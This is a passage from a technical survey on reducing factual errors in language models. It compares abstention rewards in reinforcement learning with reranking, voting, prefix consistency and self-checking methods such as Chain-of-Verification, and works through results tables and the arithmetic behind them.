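The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 60%, both with and without documents. Accuracy rose with documents and barely changed without them, but in both cases it was 6 to 8 points lower than with the two-way reward. Without documents, the model trained on the three-way reward gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one trained on the two-way reward, so most of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong.

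The reward for abstention determines how cautious the model should be. If abstaining earns a, and p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering pays when 2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
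| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score when scoring is right answers minus wrong answers. But if each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 3 and the one trained with 0 would score about −2.

Training can also lead a model to decline every question. In GRPO, if right answers earn +1, wrong answers -1 and abstentions 0, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever its group contains more wrong answers than right ones. For example, in a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +0.30. Such groups are common early in training on hard questions. Once the model declines every time, all the advantages are zero, so further training on these rewards cannot correct the behavior.

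In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse when they reran the three-way reward on Natural Questions with small training batches. Wei, Yang and colleagues caused a similar collapse by replacing their judge model with a simple matching rule. Their model then declined about 96% of questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

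KARL gives an abstention +1 if no answer in the group is right, and otherwise −1, the same as a wrong answer. Training begins with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on half of the questions, so that the model first learns to recall more answers. *TIAR* (2026) also treats abstention differently depending on how difficult the question is.

On Natural Questions, KARL raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. The three-way reward cut wrong answers further, to 11.5%, but lowered accuracy to 34.9%. Which method is better depends partly on the model. If we subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward for Llama (26.0 versus 23.4) but lower for Qwen2.5-7B (2.1 versus 6.8).

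KARL can also encourage guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer 57% of the time. In those cases, KARL would penalize the model for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

### Other questions, scorers and models

Training models to abstain transferred fairly well to other short questions. The model that Wei, Yang and colleagues trained on CRAG also made fewer errors on the other three datasets, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. In Gao and colleagues' rerun, however, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy on biomedical questions from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it slightly.

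Long answers are harder because one answer can contain both facts that a model knows and facts that it should leave out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three grades suits long answers less well. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods on both short-answer and long-answer questions, starting each from Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the methods were FLAME, FactAlign and the reward from Chen and colleagues. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, were designed for short-answer questions. KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the fact and adds this estimate to the prompt.

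| Training | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biography precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 27.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 23.5 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 27.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 29.8 |
| Precision, detail and relevance reward | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 25.4 |
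| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.6 |

No method clearly improved factuality. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers became extremely short. After training with the reward from Chen and colleagues, the share of SimpleQA questions that the model answered wrongly rose from about 15% to 53%. The reward has no term for abstention, but that omission may not be the cause. The final training stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points for any method, so the drop on TruthfulQA came almost entirely from the earlier fine-tuning.

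The comparison by Amatya and colleagues does not refute the original results from Chen and colleagues. Amatya and colleagues ran the method with only a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward stayed flat during their run, which suggests that the training had hardly begun to work. They also trained each method only once.

Changing the scorer can affect results more than changing the method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Results for abstention training depended less on the choice of judge. On CRAG with documents, the model trained by Wei, Yang and colleagues gave wrong answers 18.2% to 20.2% of the time, depending on which of three models judged it, compared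 with 42.9% to 45.3% before training.

Amatya and colleagues also did some of the human checking that the original experiment lacked. Two of them labeled 300 claims from their own models. Among the claims on which the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the same rates applied to the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the 23-point gain in precision would be a real gain of about 14 points. This estimate is rough because the rates may differ for other models and for answers from models trained to score well on VeriScore.

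Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, but Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B with the three-way reward. With retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% over the four datasets, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%. The 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell much more, from 54.1% to 18.8%.

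## Experiments with reranking, voting and self-checking

A system can also improve answers without further training, by choosing among several drafts or by having the model check its own work. Both methods use extra computation on each question.

### What limits the gain

Reranking, which returns the highest-scoring of several answers, helps only if a correct answer is among them and the scorer can find it.

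Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and writes two independent answers. Both are right 16% of the time, exactly one is right 48% of the time, and neither is right 36% of the time. A perfect scorer would raise accuracy to 64%. A scorer that prefers the right answer in 72% of the mixed pairs would raise it to 16 + 0.72 × 48, or about 51%. In general, if p is the accuracy of a single answer and q is the scorer's success rate on mixed pairs,

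accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the rest, a second draft adds nothing:

| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Best of two, perfect scorer | Best of two, q = 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every question | 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 80% on half the questions, 0% on the others | 40% | 48% | 44% |
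| 100% on two fifths of the questions, 0% on the others | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Some current models are close to the last row on easy questions. For example, almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were on questions it got wrong every time, so even a perfect scorer would have barely improved its accuracy.

More drafts make it more likely that at least one is right, but they also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are right, and a scorer gives full marks to every right answer and to 5% of the wrong ones. With enough drafts, at least one is almost certain to be right. But if the system picks at random from the answers with full marks, it will be right only 10 / (10 + 4.5), or about 69%, of the time.

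### Early tests on news summaries

The first reranking tests measured q directly. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) studied whether entailment models could reduce errors by choosing among alternative summaries. Their test pairs each of 373 source sentences from news articles with two machine-written summary sentences, only one of which is consistent with the source. They concluded that the entailment models of the time were not yet good enough to do this.

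Wang, Cho and Lewis ran the same test with QAGS, which compares answers to questions about the summary and the source:

| Scorer | Consistent sentence ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| BERT entailment model | 64.1% |
| ESIM entailment model | 67.6% |
| FactCC, trained to detect inconsistent summaries | 70.0% |
| QAGS | 72.1% |

QAGS and FactCC differ by only about eight pairs, which is too few to rank one above the other. Every pair in the test also contains a consistent sentence, whereas in practice all the drafts may be wrong.

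A scorer's results on entailment questions do not reliably predict how well it ranks summaries. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) followed an ordinary entailment model through training and found that its ranking accuracy varied widely and did not track its entailment accuracy. A model trained to judge smaller grammatical units within the sentence was more stable.

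### Reranking a biography sentence by sentence

In a long answer, the system can choose at every sentence. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write biographies of 500 people. They found that the model tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, so they tested reranking and stopping early.

For each new sentence, the model wrote five versions. The system kept the one most similar in meaning to sentences in three other sampled biographies of the same person, and rejected sentences that had already appeared. Early stopping used the same similarity measure and ended the biography when similarity had dropped too far since the first sentence. The last column multiplies the two averages, so it is approximate:

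| Method | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 44.6% | 43.9 | ~20 |
| Reranking | 53.3% | 40.2 | ~21 |
| Early stopping | 70.2% | 9.7 | ~7 |
| Reranking and early stopping | 71.1% | 11.6 | ~8 |

Reranking reduced the number of claims stated, but almost all of the claims it removed were unsupported. Early stopping raised precision much more, but it also discarded over half of the supported claims. Spataru and colleagues roughly estimated that reranking needed about 40 times as much computation as a single draft.

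The gain is unlikely to come from the scorer and the grader making the same mistakes, because the scorer compared drafts with each other while the grader checked claims against Wikipedia. The effect was smaller on 5,000 general encyclopedia topics, where reranking raised a measure of factual overlap with the real Wikipedia article from 19.5 to 20.8 and made the text 15% shorter.

### Consensus among summaries

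Minimum Bayes risk selection, a method from machine translation, returns the draft that is on average most similar to the other texts the model might have written. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined it with a check against the source. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 candidate summaries and another 64 summaries for comparison.
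2. MENLI, a metric based on entailment, compares each candidate with all 64. The average is the candidate's consensus score.
3. A second metric, FENICE or FIZZ, splits the candidate into small facts and checks them against the article. This gives the consistency score.
4. The system standardizes both scores (Z) and returns the candidate with the highest total.

total = 0.75 × Z(consensus) + 0.25 × Z(consistency)

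The consensus term penalizes a summary that, for example, gives a casualty figure that appears in no other summary. The consistency term can catch an error that many summaries share.

How much the method helps depends on the grader. These are the averages for three older summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with FENICE as the consistency metric. FIZZ compares the summary with the article, and MENLI compares it with a human-written summary:

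| Selection | FIZZ | MENLI entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 4.5 |
| Consistency only | 55.8 | 6.0 |
| Consensus only | 47.3 | 11.3 |
| Both | 52.4 | 10.4 |
| Best candidate according to each metric | 84.2 | 23.8 |

Selection by FENICE did best on FIZZ, which works similarly, and selection by MENLI did best on MENLI. The combination came second on both. The last row suggests that a better scorer could improve the results a lot, though that row also depends on the metrics being right.

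Using the same metric to rank and grade summaries shows an apparent gain even when the selected summaries are no better. Suppose 16 summaries are equally good and a metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring summary will then be expected to score about 8.8 points above the average, but only on that metric. Soetedjo and colleagues left out results where the ranking and grading metrics differed only in the reference text, but two similar metrics can still share errors.

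People also rated summaries of 50 articles for factuality on a five-point scale. The combined method scored 4.87, the unranked summaries 4.79 and consensus alone 4.74. Fifty articles are probably too few to establish differences this small.

How the model generated summaries mattered more than how they were ranked. The summaries in the table came from random sampling. When the summarizers instead searched for high-probability summaries, they scored 68.4 on FIZZ without reranking, well above any reranked result in the table. Applying combined selection to these summaries lowered the score to 65.9.

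### Voting and shared errors

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes a vote on their answers. The vote needs no separate scorer, and it works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. With enough samples, a right answer that comes up 30% of the time will win if the wrong answers are scattered, but will lose if one of them comes up 40% of the time.

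Voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. For a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over nine independent samples is right 73% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the gains and losses from voting on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34.2% to 36.9% and of a small Llama model from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. On a few problems, accuracy rose by as much as 66 or 70 points, which offset many losses.

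Reasoning can make voting less effective by producing the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The pattern remained when Althoubi looked only at problems the model got wrong in each mode. The harm to voting was smaller than these matches suggest, because reasoning also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which the vote could make a difference.

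Giving confident answers more weight in the vote did not help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting could have gained less than one percentage point overall. Answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on.

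Additional voters are worth less when their errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than that. If a shared cause, such as a popular misconception, makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong result more certain.

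Different models can make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed the same multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but a vote that counts weak models equally can be less accurate than the best model even when errors are independent.

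At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper interprets as collective knowledge that voting fails to recover. However, if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on about 98.7% of them. The share of questions with at least one right answer is the highest accuracy that selecting among the models' answers could reach, but it is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few options.

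### Regenerating the end of a trace

Prefix consistency weights votes by whether an answer reappears when the model rewrites the end of its reasoning. In the version tested in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026), the system cuts each reasoning trace after 75% of its tokens and has the model finish it again. If the new answer matches the original, that answer gets a weight of 1, and if the two differ, each gets a smaller weight, such as 1/8.

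The method can select a right answer that only a minority of traces give, because right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. On a set of science olympiad problems, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. If a question has only two possible answers and 30 of 100 traces give the right one, the right answer loses a plain vote by 30 to 70. But about 20 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones reappear. Traces whose answer changes add the same weight to both sides, so the right answer wins under this method.

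In this two-answer case, the right answer wins a large vote if the share of traces that reach it is above

r(wrong) / (r(right) + r(wrong))

where r is the rate at which answers of each kind reappear. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold is 25% instead of the 50% that a plain vote requires. For Nemotron2-9B, a smaller model, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%, which give a threshold of 45%. These are averages over many problems, and right answers reappeared less often on the harder ones, so the benefit is likely to be smaller where a plain vote most needs help.

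Iwase and colleagues tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Prefix consistency was the best tested signal for telling right answers from wrong ones in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. In the median case, it needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach essentially the same maximum accuracy. These results do not necessarily conflict with Althoubi's, which concern confidence weights, because prefix consistency obtains new evidence by generating more text.

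That evidence is not fully independent, because both endings share the first three quarters of the trace. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that stop reasoning once the answer stops changing. Answers taken from successive points in one trace share most of their reasoning, so they tend to be wrong together.

None of the four problem sets tests recall of facts. Wrong answers reappeared less often in science (about 15% to 40% of the time) than in mathematics (25% to 60%), and Iwase and colleagues suggest that gaps in knowledge may produce more varied errors than miscalculations do. If so, the method might work for obscure facts that a model has only partly learned, though probably not for firmly learned misconceptions.

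### Choosing traces by their facts or their steps

A system can also judge the reasoning itself. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues simulated this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the reasoning traces that they had already checked for false facts. They calculated the accuracy that the model would reach if the system kept only certain traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
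| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The checker could search the web, so part of the gain from the second row to the third may come from information outside the model. That step accounts for about a third of the total gain on SimpleQA Verified and half on EntityQuestions. Selecting traces that state facts required no search, but it did rely on the reference answers, because the extraction step removed any fact that gave the answer away.

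A system with web search would also have little reason to check every fact in many traces, because looking up the answer takes far fewer searches. Repeating the simulation with a checker that cannot search would show whether a model can recognize its own false facts well enough to choose among its traces.

FACT-E, a method from Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, checks how well the steps of a trace follow from each other. It multiplies two scores:

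- **Support for the answer.** The model judges several times whether the trace leads to the correct answer, and the score reflects how often and how confidently it says yes.
- **Links between steps.** The system cuts the trace and has the model write a second ending with a planted error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. The model then chooses the ending that follows better from the beginning. The score is the share of comparisons that the original ending wins.

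A model asked to rate its own reasoning directly tends to give everything high marks. Comparing two endings that the same model wrote reduces this bias, because both are in that model's style. In one example, a trace that included an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of 0 scored only 0.596, even though it reached the right value for a power of 1.

Sun and colleagues tested FACT-E on mathematics and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The second test is closer to factual recall. These are the accuracies on 500 CommonsenseQA questions:

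| Model | Vote | FACT-E, a few random cuts | FACT-E, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Checking every step was no better overall than checking a few, which is surprising if the score measures the quality of the reasoning. A planted error is only useful if the model can detect it. A trace built on a false claim that the model treats as true could pass both checks.

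### Chain-of-Verification

Self-checking methods revise one draft instead of choosing among several. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions, preferably in separate prompts that do not include the draft, so that it cannot simply copy the draft's mistakes.
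4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft answer lists Theodore Roosevelt and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each was born and answers it. If the answers are "New York City" for Roosevelt and "Boston" for Bloomberg, the model removes Bloomberg from the list.

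The method can work without outside information because a model may recall a fact when asked one way but not another. In WikiProfile, for example, GPT-5 recalled more encoded facts from direct questions than from reverse ones. A request for a list of people born in a city starts from the place, while the check asks where each person was born.

The result depends on how accurately the model answers its own checks. Suppose a draft has ten claims, six of them true, and the checks confirm 90% of the true claims and half of the false ones. If the model deletes the unconfirmed claims, 5.4 true claims and 2 false ones remain on average. Precision rises from 60% to 73%, but the model also deletes some true claims.

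### Chain of Guidance

Chain of Guidance aims at agreement between answers to different wordings of a question. Raj and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. A language model writes several rewordings of the question.
2. The tested model answers each one and shortens each answer to one or two words.
3. The system presents the short answers as multiple-choice options, along with the answer to the original question and the option "Don't know the correct answer".
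4. The model chooses an option for each wording.

On TruthfulQA, agreement measured by entailment rose from 48.2% to 90.0% for GPT-4, from 27.5% to 57.9% for Llama 3 70B, and from 21.8% to 47.8% for Llama 2 7B.

These gains do not show that the models became more accurate, because choosing from a shared list of short answers makes a match more likely even when the choice is wrong. Raj and colleagues also say that the original answer on the list is the correct one from the dataset. A user asking a new question has no such answer to supply, so the procedure is better suited to producing training data than to answering questions.

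Raj and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had produced with Chain of Guidance. People labeled the answers of Llama 2 7B on held-out TruthfulQA questions. The original model was right 49.9% of the time, a version with ordinary fine-tuning 52.3%, and a version trained on the guided data 53.1%. The test set had only about 80 questions in five wordings each, so these differences could be due to chance.

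The largest gains in agreement came mostly from fine-tuning rather than from the guided data. When Raj and colleagues updated all of Llama 3 8B's weights, agreement rose from 21.6% to 50.1% without the guided data and to 53.1% with it.
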